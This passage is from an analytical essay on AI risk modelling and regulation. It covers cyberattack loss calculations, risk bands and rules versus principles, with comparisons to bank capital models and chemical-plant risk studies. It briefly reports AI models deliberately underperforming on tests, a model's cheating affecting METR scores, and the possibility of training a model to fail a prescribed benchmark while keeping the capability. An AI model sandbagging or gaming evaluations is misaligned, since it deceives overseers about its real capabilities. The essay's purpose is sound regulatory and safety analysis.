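Records of past attacks can sometimes show which baseline is closer to the truth. The first developer's baseline implies about one success every four years and the second's implies 30 a year, a difference that would be clear from a count of successful attacks. For a common crime, a developer should therefore adjust its risk model until it matches the number of recorded successes. This is harder if the attack has never succeeded, or if analysts have already used the records to estimate one of the model's inputs. For example, the estimate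 of 350 ransomware attempts a year came from dividing recorded successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, so the same records can't be used to confirm that rate.

Murray and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking experts to estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent. In the second developer's case, the correct answers without AI would be 0.3 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, which gives a product of 0.3. The method works only if experts take the previous step's success into account. An expert who thinks about each step separately and writes 0.3 five times will produce the first developer's figure without meaning to assume independence.

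The expected loss is also a poor guide to how bad a single year could be. In the case with independent steps and AI, where the average loss is $10.2 million a year, about 36% of years would have no loss and about 2% would have a loss of $40 million or more. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes two measures from finance that account for such bad years. Value at Risk is the loss that a year should not exceed, at a chosen level of confidence, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the years that do exceed it. In this example, the 95% Value at Risk is $30 million.

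The simulation in Murray and colleagues' method leaves out how much losses vary from year to year. Its range shows only how uncertain the experts are about the average loss. A 10% probability that expected losses exceed $1 billion therefore doesn't mean that losses will exceed $1 billion in one year out of ten. A standard that requires "the 95th percentile" should specify whether it means the 95th percentile of estimates of the average loss or of losses in a single year.

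### Bayesian networks and risk bands

A Bayesian network can represent the weak and strong companies in the example, or weak and strong attackers, by giving the five steps a shared cause. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.5, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the probability of completing the attack is now

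$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^5) \approx 0.0156$$

The expected loss is $15.6 million, between the two earlier figures. If AI raises the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, the loss rises 2.5 times, to $39 million. Like the independent estimate, this result stays under the $100 million limit but fails the doubling rule, both by smaller margins. An expert answering the careful question would also have to raise the probability for the second step from 0.3 to 0.43, because an attacker who has completed the first step is more likely to be skilled.

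*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes Bayesian networks as the main tool for judging AI-enabled cyber risk. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, but the two approaches differ mainly in purpose. The SaferAI network is built to calculate the probability that the whole attack succeeds, and can't be used reliably to answer other questions about the steps. The Berkeley network is meant to combine many kinds of evidence and to be updated whenever more arrives.

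The white paper describes a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In a network, an analyst could use this to raise the estimate of how many victims a low-skilled attacker can reach, which would also change the expected loss. Benchmark results and the findings of people hired to attack the AI model could be used in the same way. A developer that updates its network often will have a different risk estimate each time, so a regulator would need to know which version supported the decision to release. The white paper illustrates the approach with phishing and doesn't propose a single definitive threshold.

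Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that precise probabilities make sense for events with little or no history. They adapt the method nuclear engineers use to estimate accident risk, but point out that nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do to calculate the reliability of a power system. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

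The calculation is also simpler. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, an assessor multiplies three probabilities: that the AI model has the capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm if it occurs. The assessor combines severity and likelihood to assign one of ten risk levels. The search for risks is much broader, though. Assessors work through the AI model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and record the results in a report card covering all the risks assessed. Murray and colleagues call this systematic but potentially overwhelming.

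Bands discourage false precision, but they can hide a real change or exaggerate a small one. Suppose they run from $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and $100 million to $1 billion. The first developer's estimate rises from $2.4 million to $10.2 million and moves up a band, crossing the boundary by only $200,000. A rise from $2 million to $8.4 million would also be an increase of about 4.2 times, but the band would not change. The second developer's rise of $100 million does not show at all because it stays within one band. The two developers also remain in different bands, so it matters just as much as before whether the steps go together.

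### Choices in the input data

Test results depend on decisions by the people who run the tests, even though they look more objective than expert guesses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and called none of these figures robust.

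At 40 hours a week, the results range from about a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks. If the experts in the five-step example had linked a horizon of a day or two to a step probability of 0.3 and a horizon of several weeks to 0.4, and the steps were independent, the expected loss would be $2.4 million or $10.2 million depending on the scoring rule, even with the same experts, formula and AI model.

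Several choices in the SaferAI method have a similar effect. The analysts link each factor to a single benchmark and pick about five of its tasks. They also assume that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true, so they have to approximate. The cyber experts' answers suggest that the choice of benchmark can affect the result. As the tasks got harder, their estimates rose more steeply for factors linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether BountyBench was more relevant or simply had a wider range of difficulty.

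The tests may also miss some of what the AI model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. This would make every scenario look safer than it is. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their risk models if they included it explicitly. They left it out and assumed that the test scores are accurate.

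### Checking a risk estimate

A developer that estimates the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 learns almost nothing about the accuracy of that estimate from a year without one, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Suppose a competitor estimates 1 in 100 and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this was 99% under the developer's estimate and 90% under the competitor's, so the ten years favour the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the AI models, the attackers and the defences would all have to stay the same during that time.

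A high estimate may never be tested, because if it leads the developer to withhold the AI model, nobody finds out what would have happened after a release. A catastrophe in the first year after a release would favour the competitor's estimate of 1 in 100 by ten to one, but would not show that the estimate was right.

Risk estimates for common harms are easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures don't change, analysts should review the model. One of their ransomware models predicts a clear rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Companies that track cyberattacks should be able to see such a rise, but they would have trouble proving that a particular AI model caused it, because new AI models and new kinds of attack keep appearing together. For biological weapons, the lack of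 attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen once AI can help.

Until such data exist, analysts can at least test their procedure. The SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities that it sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three, so he wasn't simply approving whatever he received, although the test covered only one person and three numbers. The team also found that its simulated experts' estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks that measure similar skills. This suggests that the method is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge about checks that rely on agreement.

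Experts' answers can also reveal problems. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult. The team also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as perhaps they should if they know that others disagree with them. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all. A supervisor could check a developer's records for these patterns without knowing the true risk.

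Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions most affect the result. The analyst changes one assumption at a time and recalculates. In the five-step example with AI and independent steps, raising the probability of one step from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the expected loss from $10.2 million to $12.8 million. Raising all five from 0.4 to 0.44 increases it to $16.5 million. Keeping the probabilities at 0.4 but assuming that the steps all succeed or fail together increases it to $400 million. A developer with a limited budget should therefore find out how the steps are related before it pays experts to refine the individual probabilities.

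This kind of analysis covers only what is already in the risk model. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues assign zero probability to routes to success that they haven't modelled, so changing the other numbers won't show how much those routes would add. They also expect their method to underestimate risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those separately.

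A more direct test is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before such studies begin, so that they can't adjust their risk model afterwards to fit the results. In the five-step example, a study would need about 350 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in the success rate of a step. Even then, testing the steps separately would not show whether they succeed or fail together. To find that out, the researchers would have to let participants attempt the whole attack in a safe copy of a real network.

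## Choosing between the developer's own method and a uniform one

American biosafety guidance specifies where laboratories should put handwashing sinks, while British financial law requires firms to show that fair treatment of customers is at the heart of their business. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference between such requirements mainly as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts. What Kaplow calls a "standard" is close to a principle, and it gets most of its content afterwards, when an official or a court judges what somebody did.

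Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided. A rule can be one line long, and a vague principle can come with a long list of factors, as Montana's did. The EU Code is detailed, but the AI Office will decide much of what "state-of-the-art" risk modelling means only when it judges real assessments.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start with principles. They base this on seven assumptions about the risks, the companies and the regulators, and accept that a regulator who rejects some of these might do better with more rules. A drafter can turn most of the assumptions into questions about a particular requirement, and the answers will often differ between requirements.

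### Who knows more about the risk

Developers are probably better placed than any regulator to decide how to test their own models. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. As Schuett and colleagues point out, the best technique can differ between models, and the people who built a model often know which techniques work on it. If a regulator prescribed one set of prompts for all models, some would probably score below their true ability.

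However, developers have only part of the information needed to assess risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and society's vulnerabilities. In the ransomware example, the developer would know more about how much its model raises the success rate. A security agency might know more about the number of criminal groups, which the analysts could only place between 1 and 40. That would be a reason to let developers choose how to test the model while the regulator supplies the number of attackers.

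A developer may also withhold what it knows. Schuett and colleagues assume that market pressure leads companies to spend too little on safety, but they find it unclear whether this favours principles or rules. Companies with poor incentives might interpret a principle in their own favour, or follow a rule to the letter and ignore its purpose.

Schuett and colleagues are more confident that a regulator can judge a company's method more easily than write one. In the SaferAI team's test, a reviewer caught all three falsified probabilities, which supports this a little, but a wrong number is easier to notice than a missing scenario.

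A regulator can check how much the developer's expertise matters by giving an outside team the same access to a model that the developer's staff have. If the two teams get similar results, the regulator has less reason to let the developer choose the testing method. If the staff get the model to perform much better than the outside team does, a uniform method would probably miss dangerous capabilities.

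### How quickly the method will age

Schuett and colleagues call the testing of frontier models "currently more art than science" and expect detailed requirements to become obsolete quickly. They give the example of safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. For several years, much of the work on these safeguards relied on training with human feedback. By 2024, some research suggested that intervening on the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be more effective. A rule requiring the older technique would have given companies little reason to try the newer one.

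However, some parts of a standard become outdated faster than others. Deaths per year will be as meaningful a metric in 2040 as it is now, but a benchmark stops being useful once new models solve nearly all of it. Outdated methods can also make a standard either too strict or too lax. If a rule sets its threshold at 80% on an old benchmark, every new model will exceed it, which is burdensome but cautious. If the rule prescribes an old way of prompting, new models may look weaker than they are and pass when they shouldn't.

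A drafter therefore needs to compare how long a method stays useful with how long it takes to change the rule. If a benchmark stays useful for 12 months and replacing it takes another 24, the rule is out of date two-thirds of the time. Legislation usually takes the longest to change, and standards bodies that need consensus can also be slow. It would make sense to put the harm and the metric in the law, and the benchmarks in a technical annex that the regulator can replace without new legislation.

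### Whether anyone will compare the results

In the five-step attack, two reasonable assumptions gave expected losses of $10.2 million and $400 million for the same AI model. If two developers each reported one of these figures, a regulator might conclude that one developer's model was about 40 times as dangerous as the other's, a mistake that a uniform method would prevent.

A common unit also helps within one company. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer can divide its safety budget consistently if it measures cyber and biological risk in the same way.

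Many decisions don't require companies to share a method. A developer can find out whether a new model is riskier than the last one by applying its own method to both. But a regulator needs results on a common scale if it wants to apply one limit to every company or add up the risk from the whole industry. Drafters should therefore decide what the results will be used for before they decide how much of the method to standardize.

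A reference case can make developers' estimates somewhat comparable with much less effort than a uniform method. If every developer applies its own method to the same imaginary AI model, the supervisor learns which methods tend to give high or low answers and can interpret the developers' real estimates accordingly. Bank supervisors have used similar exercises to find out how much banks' own numbers differ.

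### How companies can game each kind of standard

Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal as an example of a company gaming precise rules. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A developer could likewise train a model to fail the tasks in a prescribed hacking benchmark while leaving it capable of similar attacks.

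Developers can game a principle as well, by choosing assumptions that give the answer they want. The developer in the five-step example can meet a limit of $100 million just by assuming that the steps are independent. Setting a threshold in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may also encourage artificially low estimates, and that the estimation process can give these "an added veneer of plausibility".

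One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate how much AI helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. That makes it harder for anyone to aim for a particular total, but it also makes the independence mistake more likely, because each assessor thinks about only one stage.

Supervisors will probably find loopholes in a rule more easily than convenient assumptions in an assessment. Anyone can read the rule, and the regulator can close a loophole for every developer at once. A convenient assumption may be deep in one company's confidential file, and the supervisor has to look for it in each new assessment. Before publishing a standard, a regulator could pay a team to produce the lowest risk estimate that the draft allows. If that estimate is low mainly because of one permitted assumption, the standard should fix that assumption even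 if it leaves the rest of the method open.

### Cost and legal certainty

Rules generally cost more to write, and principles cost more to apply. Under a rule, the regulator works out the right method once. Under a principle, every developer has to work it out and the supervisor has to check every answer. The rule is cheaper overall if

$$F < n\,(c_p - c_r)$$

Here $F$ is the extra cost of writing the rule and $n$ is the number of assessments before it needs rewriting. One assessment, including the supervisor's work, costs $c_p$ under the principle and $c_r$ under the rule. Suppose the rule costs an extra €20 million to write and cuts the cost of an assessment from €1.5 million to €0.5 million. It pays for itself after 20 assessments. A speed limit would recover its cost almost immediately because it applies to millions of drivers. If the AI rule covers ten models a year and needs rewriting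 after one year, it loses €10 million.

This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which could be much larger than the administrative costs. Ten assessments a year at €1.5 million each would cost less over 60 years than one €1 billion cyberattack. If a uniform method is less accurate, the money it saves probably doesn't justify using it.

Frontier AI developers are large enough to cope with some legal uncertainty, and rules don't always make compliance easier for them. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company may need many staff to work through a long list of technical requirements.

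But supervisors need certainty too. An official who blocks a release can defend the decision against the company's lawyers more easily by pointing to a published number than by arguing that the safety margin wasn't "appropriate". A vague principle may also lead a cautious developer to do more than necessary and a bold one to do less than it should, which gives the bold one a commercial advantage. Research on care-home inspection, however, casts doubt on the idea that precise rules make officials treat companies more evenly.

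### The same blind spot for everyone

If every developer uses the same method, they will all miss the same things. Suppose five developers each have a model that makes a certain kind of catastrophe possible, and any method has a 20% chance of missing that risk.

| | One prescribed method | Five independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five developers miss the danger | 20% | 0.03% |
| Chance that at least one developer misses it | 20% | 67% |

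If developers use separate methods, it is very unlikely that all of them miss the danger but quite likely that at least one does. Whether this is safer than a uniform method depends on what happens after one developer finds the danger. If that developer has to tell the supervisor, who then asks the other four to check, separate methods are much safer. If developers keep their findings to themselves, four may hold their models back while the fifth releases one, and a single release could be enough for a catastrophe. A regulator that lets developers choose their own methods should therefore require them to report what they find, and should pass the warnings on to the others.

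The 0.03% figure is also too optimistic, because real methods are not independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same public benchmarks, so they will share some blind spots even if nobody prescribes a method.

A regulator could get some of the benefits of variety by requiring each company to use several models of the same risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists the use of multiple models as an open question and gives good reasons not to rely on one. It reviews five research traditions and finds that none is sufficient on its own. Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can mostly identify in advance how a system might fail. Some simpler cybersecurity models treat the steps of an attack as independent or nearly so. Bayesian networks can represent dependencies between steps, but large networks are hard to compute, and experts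 struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

Several risk models are more informative than one, but their results still have to be combined into a decision. The three calculations for the five-step attack with AI gave $10.2 million, $39 million and $400 million. If the limit is $100 million, the AI model passes when judged by the median but fails when judged by the average of about $150 million. A standard that requires several risk models therefore has to specify how to combine them, or leave that decision to the supervisor. It should also require their inputs to differ somewhat, since three models built on the same experts' guesses may give similar results only because they share a mistake.

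### A common threshold with a free method

Regulators in many industries set the acceptable level of risk and let companies decide how to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues see advantages in this for AI because the threshold is directly about harm to society, doesn't become outdated when someone invents a better safeguard, and gives companies a reason to look for one. They also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the threshold.

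Under this arrangement, a company may be free to choose its safeguards but still have to calculate the remaining risk in a prescribed way. If it can also choose the calculation, it can meet the threshold by changing its assumptions instead of its safeguards. Prescribing the measurement doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies can still cheat. Volkswagen could use any engine technology to meet the emissions limit, but it cheated on the official test.

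American rocket launch licensing is an example of a threshold that works with a mature calculation. The Federal Aviation Administration limits expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. According to Koessler and colleagues, the industry previously had separate limits of 0.00003 each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and switched to a single limit, roughly the sum of the three, to simplify licensing.

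Suppose a launch has expected casualties of 0.00006 from debris and 0.00001 from each of the other two hazards. It would have exceeded the old limit for debris, but its total of 0.00008 is within the new limit. The company can now reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce. A combined limit is reasonable here because the estimates for the three hazards are good enough to add together. Analysts know the planned flight path and roughly how many people live under it, and they have records of earlier launches. Nobody has comparable data for a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model.

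For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions about AI but not yet determine them. Their main use would be to set capability thresholds. The developer would start from an acceptable level of harm, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push harm above that level, and add safeguards when tests find those capabilities. The developer could also estimate the risk directly before a release. If the estimate was too high, the developer might have to notify the regulator, who could have a veto, or run more thorough tests with outside evaluators.

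Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient according to its own risk estimates, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. This seems right while estimates are so unreliable, but a company that wants to release a model will often be able to find such reasons. A regulator could at least require the company to submit them in writing before the release.

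Another option is to set two thresholds, as many industries do. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The thresholds alone would decide only the clearest cases, but regulators would still have to agree on where to set them, which is difficult even in older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

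*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, would give the regulator more control over the evidence. The regulator would write a list of requirements for each model during its training, and the developer would design tests to show that the model meets each one. The regulator could object to a weak test before seeing a favorable result from it.

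### When nobody can list the outcomes

A more basic objection is that risk estimates for frontier AI may not mean very much. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from situations the economist Frank Knight described, in which people know what could happen but not how likely it is. They think frontier AI is harder still, because nobody can list everything that could happen. Probabilities apply to a defined set of outcomes, so they argue that reasoning with probabilities loses much of its meaning when analysts can't describe that set.

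They contrast this with medicine. If doctors worry that a new drug damages the liver, they know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. It took over a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Nobody has developed the equivalent for a biological weapon designed with the help of AI.

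Kaminski raises a different concern in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She argues that risk regulation works best for harms that are easy to quantify and can make policy decisions look like technical ones. For example, whoever sets a limit of $100 million on expected losses from cyberattacks has decided how much crime to tolerate, and that it doesn't matter who the victims are.

Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid either problem. A company that releases a model accepts some chance of a catastrophe whether or not it writes down a number. If it writes "1 in 10,000" and lists its scenarios and assumptions, critics can point out a missing scenario or a wrong assumption, which is much harder to do when the company only writes "moderate".

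Carpenter and colleagues also want to keep quantitative estimates. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

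The simplest version of their mathematical model gives the total loss up to time $t$ as

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. Some catastrophes have happened before, some have only been imagined, and some have not occurred to anyone. An estimate based on history covers only the kinds that have happened before. Each new scenario adds one that analysts had previously left out. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, and expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. A story can be vivid and still look very improbable to an underwriter.

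Any list of scenarios will leave some out. Suppose the limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 500. Missing scenarios would only increase the total, so if the estimates are sound, the AI model fails. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 5,000, the true total could still be above the limit. An incomplete estimate is therefore better evidence for stopping a release than for allowing one. A standard could add an allowance for missing scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick suggested, but the size of that allowance would be largely a guess.

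### Moving from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and expect regulation to become more rule-based over time. At first, the law would require developers to keep risks at an acceptable level, and supervisors would closely watch how they did it. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, the regulator would urgently build its own expertise.

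The recommendation depends on this supervision. If a legislature adopted the principles without funding the supervisors, each company would decide for itself what risk is acceptable, and a company can change its position, as Anthropic did on its pledge to pause.

Some requirements can be rules from the start. When Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices, they concluded that regulators could already specify what information developers must report but should leave testing methods open. By the same reasoning, a regulator could specify the harm and the metric now and wait to prescribe a risk model.

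They would prefer rules more generally if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could develop such measures about as well, and if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024, they thought these conditions did not yet hold. For risk modelling, the condition about outsiders may now be nearly met, since the most detailed published methods come from groups such as SaferAI and researchers at Berkeley. A regulator could build on their work without waiting for the developers.

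Regulation doesn't always move in this direction. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules and adopted a more principle-based approach from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from AI, which is that the military developed nuclear technology first, so the regulators initially knew more than the industry did.

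A regulator that starts with principles needs a way to tell when a method is ready to become a rule. One good sign is that several developers reach similar answers on the same reference case, for reasons outsiders can check. If their answers still differ widely, prescribing one method would make the results consistent without showing that they are correct.

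## How far firms' own risk numbers disagree

Large banks have estimated the risk of the same loans and trades, and teams of engineers from several European countries have twice estimated the risk of an ammonia plant. Their estimates show how much disagreement to expect when analysts choose their own methods. Banking also shows what can happen when a firm saves money by reporting a low risk estimate.

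### How an internal model sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international minimum standards for capital. In their simplest form, these standards require capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight for its risk.

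At first the standards fixed one weight for each broad category of loan. Since 2004 they have also allowed a bank, with its supervisor's approval, to calculate the capital it must hold using its own statistical model, called an internal model. According to *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, by the economists Plosser and Santos, the weight then depends on the bank's estimates of the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would lose in a default, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point.

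A Basel formula turns these estimates into a weight. If a bank lends a company €100 million for two and a half years, and puts the yearly probability of default at 1% and the loss in a default at 45%, the weight is about 92% and the bank needs €7.4 million of capital. If it puts the probability at 0.5%, it needs €5.6 million. If it keeps the probability at 1% but halves the estimated loss, the capital also halves, to €3.7 million. Capital from shareholders usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a lower estimate usually saves the bank money every year.

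Basel therefore fixes the harm, the metric and the last step of the method, but leaves the inputs to the bank. Current AI rules fix much less, and banks have far more data on defaults than anyone has on AI-enabled attacks.

### The same borrowers and the same trades

Banks' average risk weights differ partly because some banks make riskier loans. The Basel Committee's credit risk study, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), attributed up to three-quarters of the differences among more than 100 banks to this. To examine the rest, the Committee asked 32 banking groups from 13 jurisdictions for their risk estimates for the same governments, banks and large companies.

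The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss in a default covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Because capital is proportional to the estimated loss, a bank that expects to lose 50% must hold two and a half times as much as one that expects to lose 20%.

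The Committee then estimated how these differences could affect a bank's reported capital ratio. It assumed every bank had capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then replaced each bank's own weights with the median ones. The ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10% at 22 of the 32 banks. The lowest ratio fell to 7.8% and the highest rose to 11.8%. The calculation changed only the weights for governments, banks and companies, which made up about 40% of these banks' credit risk. Applying the same deviations to all their lending had a much larger effect, although the Committee advised caution about that result.

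Banks' estimates differed partly because they had little data. Governments and very large companies rarely default, so a bank has few defaults from which to estimate its losses. During visits to 12 banks, supervisors found that some of the outliers had applied estimates from medium-sized businesses to much larger ones. Others had too few records of their own and had adjusted their figures using expert judgement. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region, perhaps because they knew those borrowers better or because they trusted them too much. The Committee warned that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong.

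For trading, supervisors can have every bank assess exactly the same hypothetical positions. Each bank has to multiply the output of its trading model by at least 3, and its supervisor can require a higher multiplier. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) gave results for 15 banks and attributed about a quarter of the variation on a diversified portfolio to supervisors' choice of multiplier. Supervisors usually don't publish these multipliers, so an outsider may think a bank is taking more risk when its supervisor has only been more cautious.

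The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on trading (December 2013) repeated the exercise with 17 banks in nine jurisdictions and added more complex trades. The table shows the capital their models implied for two large portfolios.

| | Simpler trades | All trades, including complex ones |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capital requirement | €8.6 million | €6.3 million |
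| Highest capital requirement | €18.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 24% | 26% |
| The same with every multiplier set to 3 | 26% | 30% |

The highest capital requirement was about twice the lowest for the simpler trades and three times the lowest for the full set. In the first round, a year earlier, setting all the supervisors' multipliers to 3 reduced the relative spread in banks' capital requirements from 31% to 23%. In the second round, it increased the spread slightly, so the supervisors' additions must have offset a little of the disagreement between the models.

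The Committee also recalculated the banks' main risk measure using the same length of price history, the same method of scaling from one day to ten and the same way of calculating the percentile for every bank. This reduced the spread by about a third. The rest came from differences in the gains and losses that each bank had calculated for identical trades, so a rule fixing all three settings would have left most of the disagreement in place.

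Assumptions about how risks combine also mattered. When a bank adds up the risks of its positions, it applies a discount because the positions are unlikely to all lose money together. For the largest portfolio, this discount ranged from 60% to 87% across banks. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, the bank with the smallest discount would report €40 million and the bank with the largest would report €13 million. The two estimates of the five-step cyberattack differed because of the same kind of assumption.

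Despite these findings, the Committee didn't want all banks to use the same model, because this could make the financial system less stable. It recommended narrowing the range of permitted choices, publishing more about the models and making supervisors' approval practices more consistent.

The EU has spent ten years trying to make banks' estimates of credit risk more consistent. The European Banking Authority (EBA) set out a programme for this in 2016, and banks were supposed to complete most of it by January 2022. EBA (2026) expects some banks to finish only during 2026. For loans to companies, the range covering nearly all banks' average default probabilities has narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5. The middle half of banks are about as far apart as before, and estimates of the loss in a default show no clear trend.

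These figures cover banks' actual loans, so some of the differences reflect differences in risk. To find out how much, the EBA grouped banks by their average default rate over ten years. Banks with higher default rates reported higher probabilities of default on average, but the probabilities overlapped so much between groups that default history couldn't account for all of the spread. The size of company loans relative to their collateral explained only 15% of the variance between banks' loss figures for those loans.

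### The same ammonia plant

Engineers' risk estimates can differ by even more than banks'. In the late 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 11 teams to analyse the same ammonia installation. *Uncertainties in chemical risk assessment* (Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, 1992) reported that their risk estimates differed by orders of magnitude. The teams had considered different accidents, taken failure rates from different sources and used different models of how a gas cloud spreads.

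About ten years later, a project called ASSURANCE tried to find the causes of such differences. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility, and the coordinators split the calculation into small parts to compare the teams on each. In the project's final report, Lauridsen and colleagues (2002) described large differences in how often the teams expected each accident and how much harm they expected from it. The teams that worked with probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, much as the banks agreed on which borrowers were riskiest.

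Teams that considered only the consequences could rank the same hazards in a completely different order. Suppose a storage tank bursts once in a million years and could kill 1,000 people, while an unloading hose fails once in a hundred years and could kill one. The tank ranks first by consequences, but the hose ranks first by expected deaths, with 0.01 a year against 0.001. Both teams calculated correctly but used different metrics, so a standard that fixes the metric would remove this difference even without agreement on failure rates.

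The results from banking and chemical plants suggest that firms' own numbers are more useful for deciding which risk to reduce first than for deciding whether a risk is below a limit. If an analyst overestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the ranking doesn't change, but a risk that is below the limit may be judged to exceed it.

### Honest differences and convenient ones

No team in the ammonia exercises stood to lose a permit, so the teams' estimates presumably differed for honest reasons. A wide spread is therefore not evidence of cheating. To show bias, researchers need to find that the differences favor the firm.

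Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loans. The pattern remained when they controlled for permanent differences between banks, in effect comparing each bank with itself as its capital changed. So it is not explained by some banks always being optimistic, and therefore both holding little capital and reporting little risk. The pattern was stronger for large or risky loans, where understating risk saves the most capital, and for opaque loans, where supervisors have more trouble spotting an understatement.

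Loan prices provide a second test, because a bank that reports a low risk to its supervisor but charges a high interest rate probably doesn't believe its own report. Plosser and Santos found that risk estimates from banks with little capital explained loan prices less well than estimates from banks with plenty of capital. This could also mean that the weaker banks have worse models, but worse models alone should overestimate risk as well as underestimate it.

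*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared German banks' risk estimates with how the loans later performed. It concluded that banks had systematically underreported risk, especially those with more to gain from doing so. An earlier version of the study found that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' internal models predicted. Loans made under those models also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it. This is probably the hardest evidence of bias to explain as an honest difference of method.

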